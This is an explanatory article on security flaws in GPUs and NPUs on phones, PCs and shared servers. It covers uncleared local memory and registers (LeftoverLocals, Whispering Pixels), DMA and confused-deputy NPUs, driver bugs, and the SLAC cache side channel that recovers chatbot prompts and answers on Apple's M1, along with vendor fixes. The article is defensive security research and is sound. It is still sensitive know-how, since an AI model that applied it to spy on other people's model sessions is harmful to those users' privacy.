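# Security of GPUs and NPUs on Edge Devices and Shared Servers

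## How phones, PCs and servers run programs on AI chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip, or part of a larger chip, that does thousands of small calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw pictures, but the same hardware also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. A neural processing unit (NPU) does only neural-network calculations. GPUs, NPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are all accelerators, meaning hardware that does parallel arithmetic alongside the central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs.

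Accelerator security concerns what one program can learn about another's work, or do to it, through a chip they share. This drew little attention for a long time. According to *LeftoverLocals*, a disclosure by the security research company Trail of Bits, flaws in GPUs rarely had serious consequences when the chips only handled graphics, and makers often changed the hardware and software and published little documentation. The same chips now process private conversations, cryptographic keys and models that are expensive to train, both in data centres and on edge devices, meaning phones, laptops, cameras and other machines that run a model where the user is.

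### From a prompt to the chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot app that runs its model on the laptop, the app turns the text into numbers and opens the model file. This file holds the network's structure and its weights, the numbers set during training. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, lists the usual formats for mobile apps: .tflite for Google's LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. A runtime, a software library inside the app, loads the file, reserves memory for intermediate results and breaks the network into operations such as matrix multiplication. It sends each operation to the CPU, GPU or NPU, depending on which supports it and how much memory is free.

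If the runtime picks the GPU, it calls a GPU framework, the software through which applications run their own programs on a GPU. NVIDIA has CUDA and Apple has Metal, while OpenCL and Vulkan work on GPUs from different makers and WebGPU serves web pages. The framework sends the chip a GPU kernel, a program that runs on the GPU and usually does one short job. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated.) Each layer of a neural network takes at least one GPU kernel, so a chatbot's answer takes a long series of them.

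A GPU runs many copies of a kernel at once. Each copy is a thread with its own number, which it uses to pick its share of the data. Threads come in groups, and each group runs on one compute unit, a cluster of simple cores. According to Trail of Bits, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop GPU, has 84 compute units, and Qualcomm's Adreno 740, a phone GPU, has 8.

All threads can use global memory, which is large but comparatively slow. Each compute unit also has local memory, a small, fast on-chip store that only the threads of one group share. It typically holds 16 to 64 KB, and the GPU kernel's code specifies what to copy there, usually numbers it will need repeatedly. On the Radeon, 84 units with 64 KB each make about 5 MB. This is far smaller than a model of several gigabytes, but it holds data in use at that moment, including pieces of the user's input and the model's output.

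Programs can reach the chip only through the driver, the software that controls the accelerator and sets up its memory. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* distinguishes the driver's user-mode part, which has no more rights than the app, from its kernel-mode part, which runs with the rights of the operating system. The user-mode part packs the GPU kernel and the addresses of its data into commands and sends them to the kernel-mode part through ioctl calls, which are numbered requests from a program to a device driver. The kernel-mode part checks the request, allocates memory and queues the work. When the GPU has finished, it signals the CPU. The app then reads the result from memory, picks the next word and starts the cycle again.

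The driver also fills in the page tables, which translate the virtual addresses a GPU kernel uses into physical locations and so limit what the program can reach. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA GPUs. Each process, meaning a running program with its own memory, has its own page tables in the GPU's memory, and a hardware unit looks up addresses there. Memory is divided into pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. In the entry for one of the smaller pages, 46 bits give the page's physical location, and a few more record whether the page is read-only and whether it is in the GPU's memory or in main memory. As long as the entries are correct, two apps can both use address 1000 and reach different places, and neither has an address that leads to the other's data.

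When several programs need the GPU at once, they usually take turns (time-slicing). According to Trail of Bits, on most platforms one GPU kernel finishes before the next program's starts, because GPU kernels are short and interrupting them adds a lot of overhead. NVIDIA also offers a Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs GPU kernels from different users at the same time on different parts of the chip.

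### Why any app may send its own GPU kernels

Games must supply their own programs for light and shadow, so GPU frameworks accept code from any app. Apps typically need no special rights to run this code through OpenCL, Vulkan or Metal, and phones do not ask the user for permission as they do for the camera. This access can hardly be removed. When Google and Arm tightened the rules for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in about 45% of Android devices, they blocked ioctl calls meant for debugging, profiling or outdated drivers, but had to leave the calls needed for normal operation open to all apps.

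WebGPU gives the same ability to web pages, which may come from strangers, so browsers add checks. The draft standard from W3C (2022), the web's standards body, allows two ways to keep a page's GPU kernel inside its own memory. The browser can switch on a driver mode that confines every access to the page's buffers, or it can rewrite the code to check bounds at each array access. WebGPU also sets local memory to known values before use. These checks slow programs down, and they are software with flaws of its own. According to CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026), a government alert, attackers were reportedly using a flaw in Dawn, Chrome's implementation of WebGPU. Attackers could use the flaw only after taking over the browser process that displays the page.

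### Separate and shared memory

A discrete GPU, which sits on its own card in a desktop PC or server, has its own memory. The computer must copy the model's weights and the user's input there from main memory before the GPU can start work. In phones and most thin laptops, the CPU, GPU and NPU are on one chip and share main memory, so the data can stay where it is.

Sharing memory saves time, but it also lets work on one processor affect memory that another uses. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CPU cores and GPU in Apple's M1 each have their own caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and share a further cache behind them. Work on the GPU changes the contents of the shared cache, and a program on the CPU can detect the change. NVIDIA's "unified virtual memory" is different despite the similar name. The CPU and GPU use common addresses, but their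 memories remain separate and the driver moves pages between them.

### What an NPU accepts

Apps generally give an NPU a compiled model or a buffer of commands instead of a free-form program. *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024), the Linux documentation for the NPUs in AMD's laptop chips, describes how a job runs. A compiler first turns the model into two files, a configuration for the NPU's grid of small processors and control code that directs the work. The app gives the configuration to the driver, which decides how many columns of the grid the job will get, and firmware on the NPU sets them up. The app then copies the control code into an instruction buffer, submits a command with pointers to its input, output and instructions, and goes to sleep. The firmware executes the control code, and data move in and out while the grid computes. When the job finishes, an interrupt causes the driver to wake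 the app.

This is more limited than a GPU kernel, but its design doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. The app supplies the control code, which includes the instructions for copying data to and from main memory.

### Memory access without the CPU

This copying is called direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without going through the CPU. Pinto (2025) describes accelerators as independent bus masters, which means they start memory transfers on their own. The CPU's page tables keep one app out of another's memory, but they apply only to the CPU's own memory accesses, so an accelerator's transfers bypass them.

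The usual safeguard is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU. The operating system uses a page table to specify which parts of main memory a device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. This can keep a GPU out of the operating system's private data, but it does not by itself isolate two apps from each other if the GPU can reach both apps' buffers. Isolating them also requires linking each job to the process that submitted it and programming the hardware to enforce that link.

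Manufacturers differ widely in how they separate processes' memory on an NPU. On AMD's NPU, each section of the grid carries an identifier for a process's address space, and the firmware changes it whenever the section passes to another job. Arm's small Ethos-U NPUs have neither their own memory management unit nor an external IOMMU and can read and write anywhere in memory, according to Herring (2025), in *[PATCH v5 2/2] accel*, the code submission for their Linux driver. The driver must therefore inspect every list of commands before the NPU runs it. In a third design, described in Danduri's slides for *Speed Kills*, the NPU has page tables, but all processes share one set, and the NPU doesn't record which process issued which command.

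An app on such a system may be unable to read another app's memory directly but able to make the NPU read it. Security researchers call the NPU in this case a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker tricks into using its rights for them. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) trace the problem to missing information. Operating-system restrictions do not apply to the accelerator, and it receives little information about process isolation. Danduri attributes this to the pursuit of speed, as vendors map whole regions of memory at once and skip operating-system checks to make inference faster.

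Even a correct IOMMU does not fully protect the machine. The driver has to share some memory with the device, and if it uses what the device writes there without checking it, a hijacked GPU can attack the driver through memory the IOMMU allows it to access. Lin and colleagues took control of an entire machine this way with the IOMMU switched on.

### Four kinds of failure

**Uncleared data** is data that one program leaves in memory and another can read. To test for it, Trail of Bits had one program fill local memory with the number 123 while another read local memory without writing to it first. On some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, the second program read the 123s, a weakness now known as LeftoverLocals. Wiping the memory between jobs prevents this. The Linux driver for AMD GPUs can do so by running jobs one at a time and using a small program to clear local memory and registers between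 them, as Shanmugam documents in *drm/amdgpu*.

**Side channels** are unintended signals, such as timing or power use, from which an attacker can infer secret data without reading the victim's memory. Prime+Probe, one of the most widely used techniques, works through a cache. In a simplified cache with four lines, each line holds one value, and the remainder after dividing an address by four determines its line, so addresses 100 and 200 go to line 0, 101 and 201 go to line 1, and so on. The attacker owns addresses 100 to 103, and the victim owns 200 to 203.

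The attacker first reads all four of its own addresses, which fills the cache (the prime). Then the victim runs and reads address 202. The value from that address must go in line 2, so it replaces the attacker's value from address 102. Finally, the attacker reads its four addresses again and times each read (the probe).

| Cache line | After the prime | After the victim runs | Attacker's second read |
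|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attacker's 100 | Attacker's 100 | Fast |
| 1 | Attacker's 101 | Attacker's 101 | Fast |
| 2 | Attacker's 102 | Victim's 202 | Slow |
| 3 | Attacker's 103 | Attacker's 103 | Fast |

The slow read shows that the victim used line 2. If the victim's program looks up "yes" at address 201 and "no" at address 202, the attacker now knows which one it looked up. Real measurements are less certain, because a larger program might have used address 206, which falls on the same line, and unrelated programs also displace data. Attackers therefore repeat the measurement many times. Real caches also group their lines into sets, and the rule that assigns addresses to sets can be hard to discover. On the M1's shared cache, Xu and colleagues found that a hash function computes each of the 12 bits of the set number, which allows for 4,096 sets. An attacker who cannot work out the rule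 can still measure how much of the whole cache the victim occupies, which is less precise but has been enough to recognise which website someone is visiting.

**Memory corruption** is a change to stored data that the rules do not allow. For example, if a page-table entry points to page 5 (0101 in binary) and one bit flips to make it 0111, the same virtual address leads to page 7, which may belong to another program. Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly, can cause such flips. Programming errors can also corrupt memory. The flaw in Chrome's Dawn was a use-after-free, in which code keeps using memory that it has already given back.

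**Driver flaws** are mistakes in the privileged software that checks requests from apps. The Ethos-U driver had a small one: it checked the size of most memory regions in a command list against the buffers behind them, but skipped the region for on-chip memory. As Herring explains in *[PATCH] accel*, the fix from May 2026, a malicious program could lie about the size stated in the job, so the driver now checks the region against the memory's real size. This category overlaps with memory corruption, since many attacks on drivers use a missing check to overwrite memory. Attackers often aim for privilege escalation, which means gaining rights their program was not given, up to full control of the system.

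### Three attackers

**An app or web page on the same device** gives an attacker the easiest access. When the user installs a game or opens a link, the attacker's code runs alongside the victim's, so this is called a co-resident attacker. An app can submit GPU kernels, make ioctl calls and time its own memory accesses without special rights. A web page can do less because it reaches the driver only through the browser. Google reports that since 2021 most Android exploits against drivers in the operating-system kernel have targeted the GPU.

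**Another customer on the same server** is co-resident too, but the operator decides how much the two share. Many operators separate customers with containers, which give each customer's programs their own view of files and processes but share one operating-system kernel. The customers also share one GPU driver, and containers do not automatically isolate GPU memory. Trail of Bits was able to read data left there by a program in another container. Time-slicing and MPS both put several customers on the same hardware. Renting each customer a whole GPU avoids this, and dividing the chip into fixed partitions largely avoids it. Trail of Bits thought that big providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to share GPUs without strong isolation, but could not confirm it because little about these systems is public.

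**A person holding the device** may be its owner, a thief or a competitor who bought one. The victim is often the company whose model is on it. According to Huang and colleagues, the attacker can extract the model by taking an app apart, or copy the model from memory while it runs. With the device on a workbench, the attacker can also measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Barriers between apps help little, since the attacker may control the operating system. Developers can scramble the model file or run part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the operating system cannot read. Huang and colleagues judge that the defences available for phones give only partial protection and reduce speed, but they also find that many published attacks assume conditions that favour the attacker.

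## Reading a chatbot's answers from uncleared GPU memory

LeftoverLocals is one of the simplest leaks an AI chip can have. The attacker requests GPU memory and reads what is already in it. Trail of Bits published the flaw in January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969 and used it to follow another user's conversation with a chatbot. The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's machine with ordinary permission to launch GPU kernels. The code that reads the memory can be shorter than ten lines.

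### Why the memory still holds another program's data

Trail of Bits' 123 test uses two programs, a writer that fills local memory with 123s and a listener that reads it. The listener's GPU kernel reserves an array as large as local memory and, without initializing it, copies its contents to global memory, where the listener's CPU code can search for 123. If the listener reliably finds 123s, it is reading data from another process, which can belong to a different user.

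The attack works because each compute unit's local memory passes to the next GPU kernel that runs there, and the affected chips didn't erase it in between. Page tables don't prevent this because the listener never needs an address in the writer's memory. It reads its own local memory, which is the same hardware the writer used earlier.

The operating system guarantees that an ordinary CPU program reading fresh memory finds only zeros. GPUs manage their own memory and give no such guarantee, as *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) pointed out. In GPU programming languages, reading memory before writing to it is "undefined behaviour", meaning the language doesn't specify the result. The Vulkan standard, however, requires GPU software to respect the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory, and Trail of Bits concluded that several platforms clearly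 violated this requirement. Nothing checks or logs reads of uncleared memory, so a victim has little chance of noticing them.

### From leftover numbers to words

In the demonstration, the victim chatted with WizardLM, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model ran on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models locally.

Each time it runs, a listener can copy all of the card's local memory, about 5.5 MB. The model has roughly 33 layers, so a listener that runs after each one collects about 181 MB (33 × 5.5 MB). Trail of Bits gives this as the leak per query, but it covers only one pass through the network. A chatbot makes a new pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a long answer can expose much more.

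The attacker first has to identify the model. GPUs multiply large matrices in small blocks, called tiles, and optimised software copies each tile into local memory before using it. The data left after a layer therefore includes about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of the layer's input. Over the whole network, the attacker can collect around 80 MB of weights. Many layers have hundreds of megabytes of weights, so the attacker can't rebuild the model from these fragments, but can compare them with publicly available models. A match supplies all the missing weights. Trail of Bits assumed that this comparison would be straightforward. It works only if the attacker can obtain the victim's model.

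With the model in hand, the attacker needs only the input to its last layer. This output layer takes a vector, which is a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed, and turns it into a score for each token the model could write next. Suppose the vector is just (2, 1) and the model knows three tokens:

| Token | Weights | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 and 0 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 | 2 |
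| no | 0 and 3 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 | 3 |
| maybe | 1 and 0.5 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 | 2.5 |

"No" has the highest score. Anyone who has the published weights and steals the numbers 2 and 1 can redo the calculation and get the same answer.

According to slides from a 2024 talk by Trail of Bits, WizardLM's output layer has 4,096 weights for each of 32,001 tokens. That makes about 131 million weights, or roughly 128 MB, which is far too much to steal from local memory. The vector has only 4,096 numbers, and Trail of Bits puts it at about 4 KB. (Both sizes work out at about one byte per number. As 32-bit numbers the vector would take 16 KB, which still fits in one compute unit's local memory.)

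The GPU uses the same vector to compute every token's score, so fast code keeps the whole vector in local memory, where the listener can read it. In the tests, a block of the expected size with zeros on either side marked the output layer nearly every time. The attacker then repeated the multiplication with the downloaded weights to get the next token of the chatbot's answer.

The stolen text had errors. A token appeared twice if the listener ran twice before the victim's next step, and was missing if the listener ran too late. Sometimes the attacker mistook other data for the vector and got a junk word. Slightly damaged vectors gave words with related meanings, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned other technology companies. Trail of Bits calls the fidelity high, but supports this with a recorded session rather than an error rate.

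The more serious limitation is that Trail of Bits changed the victim's software. The original llama.cpp routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector left partial sums in local memory instead of the vector itself, so the researchers replaced it with their own routine, which followed common practice for fast GPU code. They say they could have got the same result from the original with more complicated algebra. Local memory leaks without this change, but the demonstration used victim code that made eavesdropping easier.

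Timing also limits the attack, since the listener must run while the victim is using the model. This was easy on desktops and on Linux servers with several users. On phones, Trail of Bits could not keep a listener running in the background while another app was in front, but the leak worked when the two apps were side by side or when the user switched quickly between them.

### Which chips leaked and what the makers did

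Trail of Bits wrote command-line tests for Vulkan and OpenCL, an app for Apple devices and another for Android. The text of the disclosure gives a total of 11 devices from seven GPU makers, but its tables list 14 devices.

| GPU maker | Result of the test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Three GPUs leaked | Optional protection in drivers from May 2024 |
| Apple | An iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air leaked | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips and apparently some older devices |
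| Qualcomm | Two phones leaked | Firmware patch for some devices, January 2024 |
| Imagination | One phone showed only zeros, but Google found leaks on other devices | Fix in driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| Arm | Three devices returned other numbers, but no 123s | Said the numbers did not come from another process |
| NVIDIA | One GPU showed only zeros | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | One GPU showed only zeros | No reply |

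The makers had 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advised users to install the updates as they came out. On AMD hardware, installing updates is not enough. *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD's bulletin on the flaw, describes a new mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them, but the mode is off by default and an administrator has to switch it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines on which several processes would otherwise use the GPU at once.

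The mode also took a long time to reach some products. Windows drivers with it came out in June 2025 for the Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the chatbot demonstration. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a companion bulletin about the mode, lists drivers for embedded chips from 31 January 2026, two years after the disclosure.

Apple replied on 13 January 2024, three days before publication, and confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. When Trail of Bits repeated its test that month, the iPad Air no longer seemed to leak, but the M2 MacBook Air still did. The talk later in 2024 still listed the M2 as unpatched. Qualcomm's patch covered only some devices at first, and phone owners depend on their phone's manufacturer to pass on such updates. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in the ChromeOS versions it released on the day of the disclosure.

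NVIDIA may have avoided this leak because its GPUs had a similar one before. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested a server GPU, the Tesla C2050, and a home-computer GPU, the GeForce GT 640. On both, a second process recovered, in the original order, everything the first had written to local memory, which NVIDIA calls "shared memory". The second process had to run its GPU kernel before CUDA cleared this memory, which happened before the first process exited.

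Global memory also leaked. If the attacker requested the same amount of memory as the victim after the victim had exited, it received all of the victim's data. Di Pietro and colleagues tried this against a GPU program for AES, a widely used encryption method. On average, 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla recovered either the secret text or part of the key. On the GeForce only, they could also read parts of global memory that the victim was still using. This second attack relied on spilling, in which a GPU kernel that needs more registers than the chip has puts the excess in global memory.

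*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes such leaks on server, consumer and mobile GPUs. They continued after the publicity. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reports that the company's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, a flaw now known as CVE-2024-36353, and that Linux 6.10 fixes it.

### Clearing the memory, and keeping it clear

The obvious defence is to overwrite local memory with zeros before another program can read it. Developers can add this step to the end of each GPU kernel, but the compiler, which translates their code into instructions for the chip, may remove it. Compilers make programs faster by removing work that cannot affect the result. Suppose a GPU kernel stores 57 in local memory, adds 1, sends 58 to global memory and then overwrites the 57 with a zero. The kernel never reads the zero, so the result is 58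 with or without the last step, and the compiler may delete that step.

Developers can prevent this by marking the memory as "volatile", which forces the compiler to keep every read and write. Checking that the compiled kernel still writes the zeros is difficult, because few tools can analyse compiled GPU kernels and systems usually don't save them in a convenient form. Protecting an AI app would also require changing every GPU kernel it uses, and most of these come from libraries that the app's developer did not write.

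Trail of Bits therefore wanted GPU makers to clear the memory at a lower level, for example in the driver. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already did this for AMD GPUs, but with a separate GPU kernel that ran after the victim's. A listener waiting in the queue could run between the two kernels and read the data before it was wiped. To prevent this, the chip must not let any other program run between a job and its wipe.

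AMD's new mode meets this condition by admitting one process at a time and, between processes, running the cleaning program that Shanmugam documents. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes an option with less overhead for a computer that people use in turn, which is to run the cleaning program only when someone logs out. A change by Christian König, which Shanmugam approved, reduces the overhead of the full mode by running the program at each client's first submission instead of before every job. The memory needs clearing only when the GPU passes to a different client, because a program gains nothing by reading its own leftover data.

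The checks that browsers add to WebGPU code also stop the leak, because they set local memory to known values before a page can use it. Trail of Bits wrote a WebGPU listener and got only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other frameworks. But a bug in a GPU compiler might let a page get around the checks, so Trail of Bits still preferred a fix in the driver. Clearing memory doesn't stop attacks that time the GPU or its caches, whether from an app or a web page, because these attacks don't read leftover data.

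A prompt can also remain in main memory, outside the GPU. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model that ran partly on the CPU and partly on an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers put unique markers in their prompts and then searched a copy of main memory. After one request they found nine markers, and after two more they found all sixteen planted by then. This leak is harder to exploit, because reading another program's main memory normally requires more rights than running a GPU kernel. Still, an app that clears only the GPU's memory has not erased the conversation.

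### Leftovers in registers

Each GPU thread keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) found that data left in registers can leak too, on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's chips had passed the LeftoverLocals test. The two teams tested different cards, an RTX 2070 and an RTX 4070, but even on the same card, clearing local memory would not clear the registers.

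Registers are harder to read than local memory. The compilers that Pustelnik and colleagues examined never produced code that read a register before writing to it, so the attacker had to alter a compiled GPU kernel. The GPU's firmware also decides which physical registers a program gets. On the Qualcomm GPU, the attacker could find a victim's value in the register with the same number. On Apple's GPUs, the researchers saw no pattern in how registers were assigned. On NVIDIA's, they could read only values that the victim had also written to memory, and only from half of each group of 32 threads.

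Even NVIDIA's smaller leak was enough to read text, because AI software writes the result of each layer to memory. Pustelnik and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early open language model from OpenAI. Its first step replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers that depends on the token and its position in the text. The model has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so only about 51 million lists are possible, and an attacker can calculate them from the public weights.

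A run of 16 leaked numbers was enough to identify a token and its position. The researchers report no wrong or missing tokens, with each token taking 22.5 seconds to recover on an eight-core desktop PC. This attack targets text on its way into the model, so it can reveal the user's prompt, whereas LeftoverLocals recovered the answer. It has a similar limitation because the attacker must know which model is running and have a copy of it.

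An attacker could also recover up to 44.4% of one output of the first layer of a small image-recognition network that ran only once, and parts of the picture were still visible in it. Uncleared registers held pieces of what other apps were drawing, which the researchers reassembled in greyscale with a jigsaw-puzzle solver. An app could read these pieces without the permission that operating systems require for recording the screen. Two cooperating apps could also use the registers to exchange data secretly, at up to 413 megabits per second on an Apple GPU.

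A victim's GPU kernel can try to protect its data by overwriting its registers before it ends, but Pustelnik and colleagues found that this works only on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. A more complete fix is for the firmware to clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new program. Usually only the GPU's maker can add this, because the chips reject firmware from anyone else. Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm reproduced the leak in 2023 and said they were working on fixes. AMD, whose chips were not in the study, later recorded its own version of the leak as CVE-2024-21969 and recommends the same optional mode that it does for LeftoverLocals.

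Imagination Technologies' *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world* (2026), an advisory from 9 January, describes a more recent leak on devices that run some GPU work in a secure environment, separate from normal apps. Apps outside this environment could submit GPU work that read intermediate values from the registers of secure jobs. The flaw, CVE-2025-25176, affects Imagination's driver kits up to and including version 25.2 RTM. The company has since added protection to the kit but doesn't explain how the protection works, and device makers still have to include the new version in their own updates.

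CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 in MITRE's catalogue entry of the same title. That score assumes an attacker can work over a network and alter data as well as read it. Imagination says the flaw only leaks data, and only to apps already on the device, so 9.1 is probably too high. CISA's assessment from 14 January 2026 lists no known exploitation.

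## Recovering prompts through the cache shared by Apple's CPU and GPU

A chip's caches can also leak text, because a model's reads change what the caches hold. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published SLAC, an attack that uses these changes on Apple's M1. A CPU program without special privileges recovered words from prompts and answers while the language model ran on the GPU. The program used Prime+Probe, timing its own reads to detect which of its data the model had displaced from the cache.

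### A cache that treats the CPU and GPU differently

The M1's four fast CPU cores share a 12 MB L2 cache, and its four slower cores share a separate L2 cache. The CPU and GPU both use the system-level cache (SLC), which sits behind the L2 caches and the GPU's own caches. The SLC has 4,096 sets of 16 lines, and each line holds 128 bytes, for a total of 8 MB.

When the GPU reads from main memory, a copy of the data goes straight into the SLC, whereas data the CPU reads goes into the L2 and moves to the SLC only when newer data pushes it out. The SLC is therefore "exclusive" of the CPU's caches, meaning the same line is never in both. It isn't exclusive of the GPU's caches, so a model's reads displace data an attacker has put in the SLC. If it were, those reads could stay in the GPU's caches and leave no trace in the SLC.

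A CPU program can detect this by timing its reads. *EXAM* (Xu, Ding and Fei, 2025), an earlier study by members of the same group, found that a read took about 220 ticks of a 3 GHz counter when the data was in the SLC and 430 when it came from main memory, a difference of about 70 nanoseconds.

That study measured only the total use of the SLC. This was enough for a web page open in Safari to identify which of 100 websites the user was visiting in Chrome about 87 to 90% of the time. Recognising a word takes finer detail, because the attacker has to know which cache sets the model used.

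### Working out which addresses share a set

Apple doesn't publish the rule that assigns addresses to sets, so Xu and colleagues worked it out by experiment. They had the GPU fill the SLC with a large buffer and then read one test line, which displaced part of the buffer. The CPU then timed reads of every buffer line to find what had been displaced. Test lines that belong to the same set displace the same buffer lines, so the researchers could sort the test lines into groups, each corresponding to one of the 4,096 sets.

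The researchers next had to find how an address determines the 12-bit set number. Addresses on the 8 GB test machine have 33 bits. The last 7 only identify a byte within a 128-byte line, which leaves 26 that could affect the set number. The researchers assumed that each bit of the set number is the XOR of some of these 26, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of those chosen bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

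There are 2²⁶ such rules, or about 67 million. A correct rule must give the same answer for every address in a group, and that answer must be 1 for half of the groups and 0 for the other half. 4,095 rules passed, which is the number of ways to combine 12 independent rules (2¹² − 1). Any 12 independent rules from this list put every address in the right group, although they may number the groups differently than Apple does.

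The result also explains why *EXAM* had earlier concluded that the SLC ignores the lowest 13 bits of an address. *EXAM* found that lines that agreed in all those bits could still fill most of the cache, but a rule that mixes low bits with high ones would have the same effect. The studies still disagree about which line a full set discards. *EXAM* found that the choice appeared random, while SLAC found that the set discards the least recently used line.

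### Spying with and without the GPU

The attacker has to fill the SLC with 65,536 of its own lines (4,096 × 16). In the CPU-only version, it reads all of these lines, but many stay in the L2. It then reads more data that maps to the same places in the L2, which pushes those lines out into the SLC. This takes about 7 milliseconds.

In the GPU-assisted version, the attacker's GPU kernels load lines into the SLC directly in about 0.7 milliseconds. One kernel writes to the lines and a second reads them. The write is necessary because it invalidates any copy in the CPU's L2. Otherwise, the GPU would read the line from that copy and leave the SLC unchanged. In both versions, the CPU does the timing because Apple's GPUs have no sufficiently precise clock. The timing takes about 5 milliseconds.

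The CPU-only attack may still need the GPU during preparation. macOS doesn't give ordinary programs the physical addresses of their data, so the attacker has to group its cache lines by timing, and Xu and colleagues' method for doing this uses the GPU. This is a small obstacle because apps can use the GPU without asking the user for permission.

To measure how much information the SLC can carry, the researchers built covert channels, in which two cooperating programs communicate secretly. A GPU kernel sent a 1 by filling a cache set and a 0 by leaving it alone, and a CPU program read the bit.

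| Version | Correct with one set per bit | Sets used per bit | Bits per round | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-only | 88% | 4 | 1,024 | 62.5 Kbps |
| GPU-assisted | Over 99% | 1 | 4,096 | 400 Kbps |

The CPU-only channel was also over 99% accurate with four sets per bit. These speeds don't show how fast an attacker could steal text, because a real victim doesn't cooperate.

### Why looking up a token gives it away

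A language model first replaces each token with a row of numbers from its embedding table. Each token has its own row, so the GPU reads row 500 for token 500. Both the row's address and the cache sets that the read affects depend on the token.

In TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, a row has 2,048 numbers of two bytes each, or 4,096 bytes. It fills 32 cache lines of 128 bytes, which go into 32 different sets. The cache's 4,096 sets therefore form 128 blocks of 32, and each row falls into one block. The model has 32,000 tokens, so about 250 share each block. An attacker who sees which block the model used can rule out more than 99% of the vocabulary but can't yet identify the token.

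GPT-2 Medium, with 350 million weights, has rows of 2,048 bytes. Each row takes up 16 cache lines, which gives 256 blocks of about 196 tokens each. Longer rows make the attack less precise because they give fewer blocks. By the same arithmetic, a model with 8,192-byte rows would have only 64.

The attacker must first learn which block each token uses by measuring lookups in the same copy of the model. Xu and colleagues assume the computer provides the model as a shared library, so the attacker's program can use it too. To recover answers, they mapped only the 3,000 most common tokens, which made up over 95% of the tokens in their tests. This left about 23 candidate tokens per block for TinyLlama and 12 for GPT-2 Medium.

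While writing an answer, the model looks up each new token before choosing the next. The attacker identified the block containing the token at least 98.8% of the time. It then ran its own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and picked the most probable token in the block. If the text is "The patient has a high" and the block contains "fever", "river" and "seven", the attacker picks "fever". It chose the first three tokens together because there was no earlier text to use. A wrong guess can cause errors in later guesses.

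Prompts are harder to recover because the model looks up all their tokens at once, which hides the tokens' order. The attacker therefore checks a list of keywords against the blocks the model used. For example, if the tokens of a disease's name belong to blocks 7, 40 and 91, and the model used all three, that disease is a candidate. When several keywords fit, the attacker picks one at random.

| Model and type of prompt | Keyword, CPU-only | Keyword, GPU-assisted | Answer tokens, CPU-only | Answer tokens, GPU-assisted |
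|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, medical | 76.3% | 91.5% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| TinyLlama, financial | 80.5% | 94.2% | 73.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium, medical | 78.2% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium, financial | 81.2% | 94.8% | 85.3% | 88.9% |

In the keyword tests, each prompt contained exactly one keyword from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols, and the attacker had the list. Identifying the right disease from that list reveals something very private, but it doesn't recover the rest of the prompt.

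### Recovering the links in a graph

Xu and colleagues also attacked graph neural networks, which work on data about things and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. To process one person, the network reads the data of everyone linked to that person. The attacker queries the network about a person, records which cache sets the network uses, and works out whose data would produce that pattern. The attacker accepts a link between two people only if it shows up in the queries about each of them.

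On five public datasets, the CPU-only attack found 90.5 to 97.9% of the links, and 86.6 to 99.8% of the links it reported were real. Without the check from both ends, only 30.8% of the links it reported on the densest dataset were real.

This attack is slow and requires permission to query the network. The CPU-only version averaged 4,000 measurements per item to remove noise. Each measurement takes 12 milliseconds, so measuring all 2,708 items in one of the smaller datasets would take about 36 hours.

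### Conditions for a real attack

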